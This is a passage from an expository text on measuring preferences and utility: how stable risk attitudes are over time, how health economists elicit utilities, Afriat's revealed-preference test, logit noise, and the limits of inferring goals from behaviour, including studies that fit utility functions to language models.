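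Halevy and colleagues found that many choices fitted a single probability for each shape. The standard models in which a cautious agent considers several probabilities almost never explained the other choices, and much more general models of complete preferences often failed to explain them too. On some pairs of shapes but not others, many people gave answers that no complete preference with a liking for mixtures could explain. They also tended to spend longer on the pairs for which they reported a range, which makes carelessness a less likely explanation. Halevy and colleagues tested other explanations, including confusion about the procedure, unstable preferences and a liking for uncertainty, and concluded that these did not account for the results.

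Their method gives the strongest evidence that some gaps are neither indifference nor a taste for randomising, but it does this by asking which shape was larger, a question whose correct answer doesn't depend on taste and can be found with a ruler. The woman with job offers in Leeds and Lyon may have no comparable measurement to settle her choice.

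## Repeated measurements of the same people's preferences

Most of the experiments described so far took an hour or two, so they can't show how long a preference lasts. Household panels, in which the same people answer the same questions every year or so, are better suited to this. Researchers usually summarise the answers with a retest correlation, which is 1 if people differ from one another in exactly the same way on both occasions and 0 if the first answers don't help predict the second.

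Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled data of this kind on people's appetite for risk. They identified 101 panels and could use 33 of them, with 579,114 respondents and 358 measures. They sorted the measures into three categories:

- Self-descriptions ask people how willing they are to take risks, in general or in an area such as driving.
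- Reports of behaviour ask how often people do risky things, such as drinking alcohol.
- Choice tasks have people choose between lotteries, for example, or pump up a simulated balloon.

### Separating error from change

A retest correlation can fall below 1 because people have changed or because the answers contain random error. Error lowers the correlation equally whether the second test comes a month or ten years after the first, whereas change lowers it more as time passes. Bagaïni and colleagues separated the two with a model that Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, had introduced for other psychological traits. The correlation after t years is

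r(t) = rel × (change × (stab^t − 1) + 1).

Here rel is the measure's reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that is not random error. Of that share, a proportion called change depends on things that can alter over time, and stab is the rate at which this part persists from year to year. When t is 0, the formula reduces to rel. As t grows, the correlation levels off at rel × (1 − change), because some differences between people may never change. Replication Index's *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019) gives genetic differences as an example.

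Suppose two measures both have a change value of 0.5 and a stab value of 0.8, but one has a reliability of 0.6 and the other 0.25.

| | At once | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Reliability 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| With error removed | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

After five years, the second measure has a correlation of only 0.17, but the people it describes have changed no more than those described by the first. If someone's appetite for risk rises and falls within a week, the model cannot distinguish that change from error when the surveys are months apart.

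Bagaïni and colleagues estimated an average reliability of 0.61 for self-descriptions, 0.60 for reports of behaviour and 0.25 for choice tasks. Reliability for reported behaviour ranged from 0.18 for ethical risks to 0.91 for smoking. Correlations fell substantially as the interval between tests grew, but they fell less for choice tasks, where they were lower to begin with. All three categories showed some change but also long-term stability, with similar estimates of change and its persistence.

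An earlier analysis, *Risk Preference* (Mata, Frey and colleagues, 2018), estimated the correlation after five years at around 0.5 for self-descriptions and 0.2 for choices between lotteries. Dividing these figures by the reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25 gives about 0.8 in both cases. The calculation is rough, because it combines different datasets and the figure for lotteries is very uncertain. But it suggests that whatever the lotteries measure may be about as stable as what self-descriptions measure, and that most of the apparent instability comes from measurement error.

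Self-descriptions are more stable in middle age than in youth or old age, and reports of drinking, smoking and drug use follow a similar pattern. Bagaïni and colleagues found no such pattern for choice tasks, but they had far less data on those tasks. They also found that differences between panels explained 19% of the variation in retest correlations, while the length of time between tests explained 7%. How a survey is run may therefore affect how stable people appear more than the time between tests does.

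### Poor tests and missing preferences

A reliability of 0.25 means that three-quarters of the variance in people's scores is error. That error may come from the test. Suppose a task consists of ten choices between a safe option and a risky one, and a cautious woman prefers the risky option in only two. If she answers carefully, she scores 2. If she is tired next year and picks at random half the time, she will score 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 on average, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that she has become more willing to take risks.

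Mechera‑Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, argue that researchers have mistaken errors for preferences when comparing people. In most tasks, random answers look like a preference for risk, so people who make more errors seem more willing to take risks. They pooled 62 results from 30 studies and found no credible link between cognitive ability and risk aversion. They attribute the apparent links to biased tasks, and warn that tiredness or lack of motivation could similarly be mistaken for a change in preference.

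But we would also expect low reliability if people had no settled preference to measure. Omar, who can't compare the mountains with an even chance of the coast or home, might pick the mountains this year and the gamble next year without any error or change of taste. We can't distinguish his case from the tired woman's by a retest correlation.

Choices with unknown chances seem to be less stable than choices with known ones. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* describes a study by Duersch and colleagues in which 85% of people had consistent attitudes to known risks over two months, but only 57% did for unknown ones. We would expect this if many people have wide gaps in their beliefs about unknown chances, as Cettolin and Riedl's experiments with urns suggest. Duersch and colleagues offered another explanation, that people could not remember their earlier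 choices. If they are right, some of the stability in retest studies may come from people repeating a remembered answer.

### Whether people have a general appetite for risk

If all the measures reflected one stable trait, people who scored high on one should score high on the others. Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.17 between different measures taken at the same time. The table gives the averages within and between categories.

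| | Self-descriptions | Reported behaviour | Choice tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-descriptions | 0.41 | | |
| Reported behaviour | 0.06 | 0.21 | |
| Choice tasks | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Random error makes any two measures agree less. Dividing their correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities corrects for this. For self-descriptions and reported behaviour, the corrected correlation is 0.06 ÷ √(0.61 × 0.60), or about 0.1, so error can't be the main reason these two categories disagree. Bagaïni and colleagues likewise found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. Whether the measures concerned the same area of life mattered much more.

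Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, looked for a general trait more directly. They gave 39 measures to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in a day-long session. Their model let each measure reflect both a general factor, which they called R, and narrower factors such as a liking for risky recreation. The model explained 31% of the variation in scores, and R accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total.

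R was also stable over six months. Among the 109 participants who repeated the measures, its retest correlation was 0.85, compared with averages of 0.68 for self-descriptions and 0.46 for choice tasks. Some of this advantage could come from combining many measures, which reduces error. But combining several lottery tasks into one factor did not raise the retest correlation by a similar amount, so Frey and colleagues conclude that R measures something lasting.

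However, R explained almost nothing about what people did in the choice tasks. When Frey and colleagues ranked participants on each task and averaged the ranks, the result was close to what random rankings would produce. They suggest that people construct their preferences in response to each task's format. Correcting for error did not close the gap between tasks and self-descriptions, although corrections based on such unreliable tasks can be far off. The correction raises the agreement among choice tasks from 0.20 to 0.8 using the averages above, but only from 0.08 to about 0.17 using Frey and colleagues' own averages.

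Expected utility theory doesn't require a person to be equally willing to take risks in every part of life. In the theory, her caution about money depends on how her utility rises with money, which need not be related to how she feels about cigarettes or white-water rafting. Someone who smokes heavily and keeps all her savings in the bank may still have a utility function. It is harder to reconcile the theory with a person whose choices show different attitudes to risk in two tasks that both offer money at stated chances. That would mean either that the tasks measure her preferences with a lot of error or that the method of asking changes the answer, as it did with Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets.

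### Stable ranks and unstable people

Even a perfect retest correlation doesn't imply that anyone's utility function has stayed the same. Suppose three friends are asked at age 30 and again at 60 what guaranteed amount they would value as much as an even chance of £100 or nothing.

| | At 30 | At 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | £50 | £40 |
| Ben | £40 | £30 |
| Cleo | £30 | £20 |

The retest correlation is 1, because the friends are in the same order and just as far apart. But all three have become more cautious, and none has the same utility function for money as at 30. Mata and colleagues make the same point about intelligence. One of the most stable findings in psychology is that people keep their rank in intelligence, yet lack of sleep lowers everyone's performance, and reasoning and memory decline with age. People's self-described willingness to take risks also tends to fall with age.

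To find out whether Ana's preferences had changed, a researcher would have to ask her the same questions several times at each age, then check whether her answers differed more between the two ages than within each one. Panels that ask each question once a year can't make this comparison for individuals.

More frequent surveys might reveal changes that yearly ones miss. For *Time-varying risk and time preferences*, Goossens and Knoef (2025) surveyed Dutch adults every day for most of March and December 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each person made 20 decisions about how to divide €10,000 between an earlier and a later payment. Goossens and Knoef used these decisions to estimate each person's risk aversion, yearly discount rate and present bias, the extra weight on immediate rewards that led Leila to break her plan.

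The monthly figures hardly differed. Median risk aversion was 1.687 in March and 1.688 in December, and the median discount rate rose from 2.3% to 2.4%. But people's answers were more cautious and more patient on days when hospital admissions for COVID-19 were growing faster. With daily growth in admissions 73 percentage points higher, the model's estimates were 1.774 for median risk aversion and 0.8% for the discount rate. Goossens and Knoef suggest that fear made people avoid risk and that uncertainty made them want to save.

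Goossens and Knoef conclude that individuals' preferences vary from day to day, but their data support this only weakly. In March, 2,020 people answered, about 67 a day, and in December 246 did. At most 246 people can have answered in both months, so the daily movements mostly come from comparing different people. When Goossens and Knoef separated changes within a person from differences between people, their estimates of the former were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The same respondents' answers to simpler questions about risk and patience showed no link with hospital admissions. Goossens and Knoef think these questions were too coarse to detect the link, but it could also be that the link depends on their main method.

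A person's answers may really change even if her preferences don't. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (2026), a study of an earthquake in Italy, argues that people's stated patience responds to changes in their income. A man who is short of money this month may ask for the earlier payment even though he cares about the future as much as before. Income probably doesn't explain the Dutch results, since Goossens and Knoef found the same pattern among 1,406 respondents whose income had stayed the same.

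### Values after a change of job or country

Most of these data concern risk, so we can learn little from them about whether people keep ranking jobs or ways of life in the same order. *It's complicated* (2026) instead uses spending to test whether stable preferences could explain what people buy both as singles and as members of couples. In three household panels, the evidence points against this. The test has to assume something about how couples decide together, since their purchases reflect the wishes of two people.

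Psychologists have also followed people's values through major life changes. Pettigrew's example of Aneri assumes that joining the police would make her value conformity more. *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions* (Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, 2014) tested almost exactly this. Police recruits in England rated the importance of various values in the second week of training and again nine months later, after they had worked alongside experienced officers and made arrests.

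In the second week, the recruits already valued conformity and power more than other Britons of their age, and self-direction less. Over the next nine months, their values did not become better suited to the job. Bardi and colleagues infer that people choose work that suits the values they already have. Only 39 recruits completed both surveys, so the study could easily have missed a small change, and nine months is a short part of a career. Still, the study gives someone in Aneri's position little reason to expect a large, rapid change in values.

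University students gave similar results. From the start of their degrees, psychology students cared more about other people's welfare and less about power than business students did. Applicants differed in the same way 8 to 11 months before their courses began. Neither group moved further towards its subject's typical values over the next two years. Some individuals' values did change in line with their career plans. For example, psychology students who were considering management in their third year tended to value power more than they had before. Bardi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the plans had changed the values or the reverse.

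Migration had a larger effect. Bardi and colleagues surveyed 151 Poles within three months of their arrival in Britain and twice more over the next year and a half. The migrants' values became more like those of British people overall, but they arrived valuing self-direction about as much as the British did and ended up valuing it more. Bardi and colleagues suggest that values change when many parts of life change at once, because someone who has changed only her job can still pursue her old values in her spare time. The study didn't follow a similar group who stayed in Poland, so some of the change might have happened anyway.

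Random error is unlikely to explain all such changes, because they follow a pattern. *The structure of intraindividual value change* reports four studies in which people who came to care more about one value also came to care slightly more about compatible values and less about conflicting ones.

Ratings of values are still far from a utility function. Bardi and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating from all of that person's ratings, because some people rate everything highly. The adjusted scores show which values a person puts first, but a recruit who came to care more strongly about everything would appear not to have changed. Aneri would need to know about such a change before she could use Pettigrew's method to average her present and future utilities.

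## How utility is estimated from interviews and from choices

The interviewer who found Nora's utility for a week in the mountains assumed that she could say exactly when she was indifferent, and that any other method would have produced the same number. Health economists have tested the second assumption most thoroughly, because health services use such interviews to decide which treatments to pay for. Other researchers instead infer utility from what people buy or choose. Both approaches can produce a number even for someone whose preferences have gaps or depend on the question.

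### Ways to ask

Health economists measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, death counts as 0, and a year in poor health counts as a weight that represents its utility. Suppose Grace is 50, has chronic back pain and expects to live another 20 years. An interviewer could find her weight with any of these methods:

- Standard gamble: Grace chooses between 20 years with the pain and a treatment that gives her 20 years in full health with probability p and kills her at once otherwise. As with Nora, the interviewer varies p until she is indifferent, and that p is the weight.
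- Certainty equivalent: The interviewer fixes the gamble and varies the sure outcome, such as the number of years with the pain.
- Time trade-off: Grace chooses between 20 years with the pain and t years in full health. If she is indifferent when t is 12, the weight is 12/20 = 0.6, and her 20 years count as 12 QALYs.

The time trade-off involves no probabilities and is still in regular use. For *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers* (2026), interviewers read descriptions of life with a blistering skin disease to members of the British public. They then offered a choice between 10 years with the disease and some number of healthy years, and varied that number.

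Using 12/20 as the weight assumes that every year of life adds the same utility. If the utility of living T years in full health were proportional to √T, Grace's answer would mean that u × √20 = √12, so the weight u would be 0.77. The number of years in the question can also affect the result. Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015), in *The time horizon matters*, asked people in the UK to value three states of osteoarthritis, using both a 10-year period and the person's own life expectancy. Scores tended to be lower when the question used life expectancy.

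*Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) proposed a trade-off method that works even if people misjudge probabilities. Wakker and Deneffe asked people to imagine that they had one of two diseases with the same symptoms and had to choose an operation immediately.

| | Years of life with disease 1 | Years of life with disease 2 |
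|---|---|---|
| Common operation | 5 | 6 |
| New operation | 2 | Y |

Each person named the Y that made the operations equally good. Call this x₁. Wakker and Deneffe then replaced the 6 with x₁ and asked for a new Y, which we can call x₂. If q is the probability of disease 2, the two answers imply

q[u(x₁) − u(6)] = (1 − q)[u(5) − u(2)]

q[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = (1 − q)[u(5) − u(2)].

The right-hand sides are the same, so going from 6 years to x₁ adds as much utility as going from x₁ to x₂. The probability q cancels out, so the interviewer doesn't need to know it, as long as the person treats it the same way in both questions.

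On average, people gave 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The steps grow from 5.3 to 8.4 years, which suggests that later years add less utility than earlier ones. Each answer becomes part of the next question, so any error carries forward. Wakker and Deneffe had to drop 13 of their 54 participants, mostly for contradictory or missing answers. For four of them, no lifespan in the last question was long enough to make the operations equally good.

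### How far the methods disagree

Twenty of the participants also answered standard-gamble questions about the lifespans they had named. If 6 years has a utility of 0 and the longest lifespan has a utility of 1, the trade-off method gives the three lifespans in between utilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Under expected utility theory, the standard gamble should give the same utilities. Wakker and Deneffe ran a similar experiment about money, in which 35 people answered the gamble questions.

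| Utility from the trade-off method | Standard gamble, years of life | Standard gamble, money |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.535 | 0.358 |
| 0.50 | 0.698 | 0.563 |
| 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.793 |

The standard gamble made people look far more cautious, especially about their lives.

Lipman, Brouwer and Attema compared the standard gamble with the time trade-off in *QALYs without bias?* (2019). They asked 97 students in Rotterdam to imagine falling ill at 50 with 20 years left to live.

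| Health state | Time trade-off | Standard gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Slight problems with walking and usual activities | 0.665 | 0.750 |
| Moderate problems with walking, slight problems with usual activities, slight pain | 0.605 | 0.706 |
| Moderate problems with walking and usual activities, slight problems with self-care, severe pain | 0.390 | 0.518 |

Differences of this size can change a funding decision. Suppose a £100,000 treatment gives someone in the worst of these states ten years of full health. Under the time trade-off, it adds 10 × (1 − 0.390) = 6.1 QALYs, at about £16,400 each. Under the standard gamble, it adds 4.8, at about £20,700 each. A health service that pays up to £20,000 per QALY would fund the treatment if it used the time trade-off, but not if it used the standard gamble.

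People can give inconsistent answers when an interviewer reverses a question. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, gave students in Murcia a standard gamble, asking what chance of success would make it as good as, for example, 24 years with moderate pain and some problems walking. At least a week later, they set the chance of success to each student's answer and asked how many years in that state would be as good as the gamble. A consistent student would have said 24, but the median answer was 27. When the original question used 13 years, the median was 17, and when it used 38 years, the median was 42.

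The same students gave lower values when neither option was certain. In one task they compared a 0.35 chance of the 24 years in poor health with a smaller chance of 24 years in full health. Both options otherwise led to death. The median student was indifferent when the smaller chance was 0.17, which gives a utility of 0.17/0.35 = 0.49, compared with a median of 0.68 from the original standard gamble.

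### Probability weighting and loss aversion

Many economists explain these gaps with prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 as a description of how people actually choose. It differs from expected utility theory in two ways that matter here. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. They also give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. In later work, Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a loss typically counts 2.25 times as much as a gain. They described the weight that people give to a probability p with the formula

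w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ is about 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

Suppose Grace's true weight for a year with back pain is 0.4, she fits these estimates, and she takes her 20 years with the pain as her reference point. In the standard gamble, success would be a gain of 0.6 and death a loss of 0.4. At p = 0.67, she treats the chance of success as 0.51 and the chance of death as 0.35. The gain is worth 0.51 × 0.6 and the loss 2.25 × 0.35 × 0.4, both about 0.31, so she is indifferent and the interviewer records a weight of 0.67 instead of 0.4.

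In the time trade-off, 12 years in full health would give her a gain of 12 × 0.6 = 7.2. She would give up 8 years worth 0.4 each, a loss of 3.2, which she weights as 2.25 × 3.2 = 7.2. The gain and the weighted loss are equal, so she is again indifferent, and the interviewer records a utility of 12/20 = 0.6. Both recorded utilities are too high because she dislikes losing what she has, and they differ because only the gamble involves probabilities.

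An analyst can run the calculation backwards to recover 0.4. Lipman and colleagues did this after measuring each student's loss aversion, probability weighting and valuation of extra years. The gaps between the methods fell from 0.085, 0.101 and 0.128 to 0.014, 0.014 and 0.039, and none remained statistically significant. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh applied a similar correction in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off* (2022), using interviews in which 150 members of the public valued health states, including some worse than death.

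### What the corrections assume

The analyst has to decide that loss aversion and probability weighting are distortions and not part of what Grace wants. If she cares more about keeping the years she has than about improving them, a corrected utility misrepresents her. Lipman and colleagues use the word "bias" only for departures from the standard model, and do not claim that loss aversion is irrational.

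The analyst also has to know Grace's reference point. If she compared everything with 20 years in full health, death and the years of pain would both be losses, and the formulas above would not apply. Lipman and colleagues found no earlier research on which reference point people use in the time trade-off, so they assumed it was the years in poor health.

Correcting utility estimates with prospect theory also requires the theory to be right. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, removed the discrepancies between standard gambles and certainty equivalents using published estimates of loss aversion and probability weighting. When Bleichrodt's later study in Murcia applied Tversky and Kahneman's estimates to five methods, between four and seven of the ten pairs still differed significantly, depending on health state and number of years. Choosing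 the values that brought the methods as close together as possible reduced this to between one and four, but that procedure favours agreement by design. Harrison and Swarthout, in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, conclude that the modern version of the theory needs to explain their experimental data much better.

Two methods can also agree on a wrong number. After correction, the students in Lipman and colleagues' study valued life with slight problems walking and doing usual activities at about 0.5, as if they would give up half their remaining years to avoid those problems. The official Dutch value for the same state is 0.876, and the correction moved the students' answers further from it. The raw answers may have been poor to begin with, since the students were young and healthy, and 29 of the 97 valued some health state below one that was clearly worse.

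### When purchases fit a utility function

Purchases avoid some of these problems, because shoppers don't have to imagine dying or report a point of indifference. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat worked out which finite lists of purchases fit a utility function. The function must rank more of every good as better, because otherwise one that gives every basket the same number would fit any list.

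If someone maximising a utility function buys basket x when she could have afforded basket y, x must be at least as good as y. If y cost less than x, x must be strictly better, because she could have bought y and had money left for more. Afriat's theorem states that some utility function fits all the purchases if and only if these comparisons never form a cycle that includes a strict comparison. Gorno and Monteiro's condition for a one-way utility rules out the same kind of cycle.

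The proof also shows how to construct a function. Write p_t for the prices on shopping trip t, x_t for the basket bought, and p_t·x for the cost of any basket x at those prices. If there are no forbidden circles, we can find a utility v_t and a positive number m_t for each trip such that, for every pair of trips s and t,

v_s ≤ v_t + m_t(p_t·x_s − p_t·x_t).

The function u(x) = min_t [v_t + m_t(p_t·x − p_t·x_t)] then fits every purchase.

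Suppose Ines spends £10 a week on apples and bread.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Ines buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £1 | £2 | 4 apples, 3 loaves |
| Week 2 | £2 | £1 | 3 apples, 4 loaves |

Each basket would have cost £11 in the other week, so she never turned down one for the other and there is no circle. Writing a for apples and b for loaves, all of these functions fit her purchases:

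- min(a + 2b, 2a + b) gives both baskets 10, so she is indifferent.
- min(a + 2b + 1, 2a + b) gives the first basket 11 and the second 10.
- min(a + 2b, 2a + b + 1) gives the first basket 10 and the second 11.

We therefore can't tell which basket she prefers. More purchases at other prices would rule out some utility functions, but any finite list of purchases is consistent with many. And because she is choosing only among sure outcomes, her purchases don't show her attitude to risk.

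Passing Afriat's test doesn't show that her preferences are complete either, because someone who fills gaps in their preferences consistently, as Ariely and colleagues' buyers did after their first answer, will also pass.

### How nearly consistent people are

Suppose Ines had bought 2 apples and 4 loaves in week 1, and 4 apples and 2 loaves in week 2. Each basket costs £10 when she buys it but would have cost £8 in the other week. Each basket must then be strictly better than the other, so no utility function fits.

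In 1973 Afriat proposed an index of how serious such a failure is. We count only the baskets that cost up to a fraction e of Ines's £10, rather than every basket she could have bought. The critical cost efficiency index is the highest e for which the circles disappear. For Ines it is 0.8, because neither basket costs less than the reduced budget of £8. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat’s Efficiency Index*, interpret the index as a measure of overspending. On their reading, Ines may have a utility function but spend more than she needs to reach the utility she is aiming for.

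Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, measured the index in a large sample of Dutch adults. Each person divided tokens between a red account and a blue one 25 times, and chance determined which account paid out. The exchange rate between the accounts varied each time, like the prices of apples and bread. Silverman (2015), one of the researchers, gives the scores of 1,182 people. The average was 0.881 and the median 0.930, so we would have to cut the median person's budgets by 7% to remove every contradiction. A quarter of people scored 0.998 or more, and a tenth scored 0.676 or less.

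In a 2010 draft of the study, people with more education and higher incomes were more consistent on average, and men were more consistent than women. In the published version, a one-standard-deviation increase in consistency was associated with 15% to 19% more household wealth. The association remained when Choi and colleagues accounted for other differences between households. It doesn't prove that inconsistent choices make people poorer, since a habit of paying attention could improve both consistency and savings.

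A high score is also limited evidence of good decisions. Someone who puts every token in the blue account scores a perfect 1, because her choices fit a utility function that counts only blue tokens. But both accounts are equally likely to pay, so whenever red tokens are cheaper, she could have had the same chance of a larger prize by buying those instead. The index tests only whether some utility function fits the choices, so a high score doesn't show that they fit expected utility theory. The index can also equal 1 when the choices contain a forbidden circle, if one of the rejected baskets cost exactly as much as the one bought.

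Any such score should be compared with what random choices would produce. Gerasimou had to discard an average of about 11 of each person's 50 gift-card choices, and at most 28, before a utility function fitted the rest. He then simulated 10,000 people who chose at random, and had to discard at least 25 choices for each of them. Most real people were therefore much more consistent than the simulated ones, though few were perfectly consistent.

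### Choices with random error

Afriat's test treats each choice as exact. Random-utility models instead assume that people usually choose the better option but sometimes don't. In the most common version, the logit model, the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B))/μ)),

where μ is the amount of noise. When μ is close to 0, the person almost always picks the option with higher utility. When μ is very large, she picks each about half the time.

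Suppose a man takes the bus instead of the train on 73% of mornings. The formula gives (u(bus) − u(train))/μ = 1. The difference in utility could be 1 with noise of 1, or 10 with noise of 10, and we could not tell which by observing more mornings. A colleague who takes the bus on 95% of mornings has a ratio of about 2.9. Her preference for the bus over the train may be nearly three times as strong as his, or her choices may just be less erratic. Analysts usually set μ to 1. This does no harm when they predict one person's choices in familiar conditions, but it can mislead them when they compare people or combine data from calm and hurried mornings.

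The logit model also treats an inability to compare two options as indifference between them. If the man chose each option half the time, we would infer that the two had equal utility. We would need something like the small-improvement test to find out whether he was unable to compare them.

An analyst who assumes a particular form for the utility function can estimate the noise separately, but the result depends on that form. *Eliciting risk attitudes* (Crosetto 2025) gives estimates that Crosetto and Antonio Filippin obtained using u(x) = x^r for money. A person with r = 1 cares only about average winnings, and a lower r means more caution. The last column below converts their estimates for men into the sure amount that would be as good as an even chance of £100 or nothing.

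| Task | r | Sure amount |
|---|---|---|
| Ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery | 0.43 | £20 |
| One pick from a list of 50-50 lotteries | 0.69 | £37 |
| Collecting boxes, one of which hides a bomb | 0.70 | £37 |
| Dividing money between a safe and a risky investment | 0.86 | £45 |
| Pumping up a balloon that may burst | 1.13 | £54 |

Crosetto's simulations show that the mechanics of the tasks account for some of these differences but not all of them.

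He also warns against adding noise to differences in utility when studying risk, an objection that Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester published in 2018. Suppose the choice is between a sure £20 and an even chance of £40 or £5, with μ = 0.1. The model predicts that someone with r = 0.5 takes the sure amount 87% of the time. Someone with r = 0.1 is more cautious and should take it more often, but the predicted rate is only 60%. The lower r shrinks the difference in utility between the two options, so the noise reverses the choice more often. Letting r vary randomly from one choice to the next avoids the problem.

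A utility function estimated from people's choices may not be the one that guides their everyday decisions, even after correcting for measurement error. Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023), in *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*, gave 4,282 Dutch people four tasks that measured risk preferences with real payments. Correcting for measurement error raised the correlations between tasks from 0.20–0.45 to 0.30–0.88. Yet each task was related to at most three of seven real-life behaviours, such as holding investments or being self-employed, while each self-reported measure of willingness to take risks was related to at least six.

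### Separating goals from errors

The logit model assumes that people's mistakes are random and that they choose the better option more often than not. People also make systematic mistakes, and to allow for these, an observer has to infer both what a person wants and how she goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone is not enough to infer both.

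An agent can be modelled by a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases. Suppose an observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, and call this behaviour π. Every reward function can be paired with a planner that turns it into π, because one possible planner produces π whatever the agent wants.

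Consider a man who eats cake every afternoon and tells his friends he would like to lose weight. All of these explanations fit what he does:

- He wants exactly what he does and pursues it perfectly.
- He wants the opposite and always picks the worst option by his own standards.
- He wants nothing and acts out of habit.
- He wants to lose weight, likes cake and has limited self-control.

Watching the cake-eater in more situations wouldn't help, since each explanation can account for whatever he does. His remark about losing weight is also behaviour, so it fits every explanation too. This problem is deeper than the one with the bus and the train, where we at least knew which option the man preferred. If a machine tried to help the cake-eater by guessing his goals, we could not rule out that it would do at least half as badly as possible.

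When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to produce the man's behaviour. The first three add almost nothing to this, so they are among the simplest possible. The fourth also has to specify how weak his self-control is and when it fails. Reversing both the goal and the planner gives an equally good fit and adds almost no length, so we can't even use simplicity to determine whether he likes cake or hates it.

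Armstrong and Mindermann prove the part of the argument about the first three explanations, assuming a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex, and support this with examples. For instance, anyone who fully describes a shopper's biases would have to say why an arbitrary number changes what she will pay for chocolates more than what she will pay for wine.

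People still judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are reasonable and which mistakes are ordinary, and that they didn't learn these assumptions from observing behaviour alone. Economists rely on such an assumption when they correct for loss aversion, as does anyone who treats the cake-eater's remark as better evidence of his goals than his eating.

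Later work examines how much an observer needs to assume. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, trained a neural network to learn the planner from simulated behaviour. Learning the planner sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned less accurately than an exact method, and the loss from this outweighed the gain. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far a person can depart from each of the standard models of behaviour, including one much like the logit model, before an observer who relies on that model draws wrong conclusions about the reward function.

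Researchers have also fitted utility functions to the choices of language models. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) had models choose between pairs of outcomes described in text, then fitted a random-utility model in which each outcome has an average utility and its own amount of noise. This fitted the choices of more capable models better, and the estimates changed little when the questions were reworded or translated. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested the cultural preferences of leading models and found much less stable answers, which shifted considerably with the format of the question. The two studies asked about different things, so stable answers to one set of questions don't guarantee stable answers to another. *Utility Engineering* also required models to pick one outcome from each pair, so they could not report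 being unable to rank the two.

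## Deciding with a partly known utility function

Interviews and records of choices seldom reveal an exact utility function, and no single function describes someone like Omar, whose preferences have a gap. People still have to choose, for themselves or for others. How much the missing information worsens their decisions depends on how large the errors can be, which options are available and what rule they follow when the remaining candidate functions rank the options differently.

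### When an estimate is good enough

Suppose an analyst fixes the scale, with home at 0 and the coast at 1, and estimates the utility of every outcome with an error of at most e. Expected utility is an average, and an average of errors can't exceed the largest of them, so the analyst's figure for each option is also within e of the truth. Write U for an option's true expected utility and Û for the estimate. If A has the highest estimate and B is truly the best, then

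U(A) ≥ Û(A) − e ≥ Û(B) − e ≥ U(B) − 2e.

The first and last steps follow from the limit on the errors, and the middle step holds because the analyst chose A over B. Choosing by the estimates therefore loses at most 2e of expected utility. By the same reasoning, if A's estimate is more than 2e above every other option's, A is the best option.

The loss is often smaller than 2e, and reaches it only when the analyst overrates A by the full e and underrates B by the full e. Nora's two answers put her utility for the mountains between 0.65 and 0.75, so an estimate of 0.7 is wrong by at most 0.05. The values of the coast and home are fixed by definition, so if she uses 0.7 to choose between the mountains and any lottery over the other two, she can lose at most 0.05.

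The same argument applies to Omar. Every utility from 0.3 to 0.6 is within 0.15 of 0.45, so if he always chooses as though the mountains were worth 0.45, he gives up at most 0.15, measured by any utility function in his set.

The guarantee fails if the errors have no limit. Suppose an analyst estimates the utility of every outcome to within 0.01, except for ruin, which he puts at −10 when it is really −10,000. A 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin then seems to lower an investment's expected utility by only 0.01, when it really lowers it by 10. A large enough error about ruin can cause a loss of any size. This problem can easily arise with functions like Bernoulli's logarithm, which falls without limit as wealth approaches zero.

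### Rough weights and flat maxima

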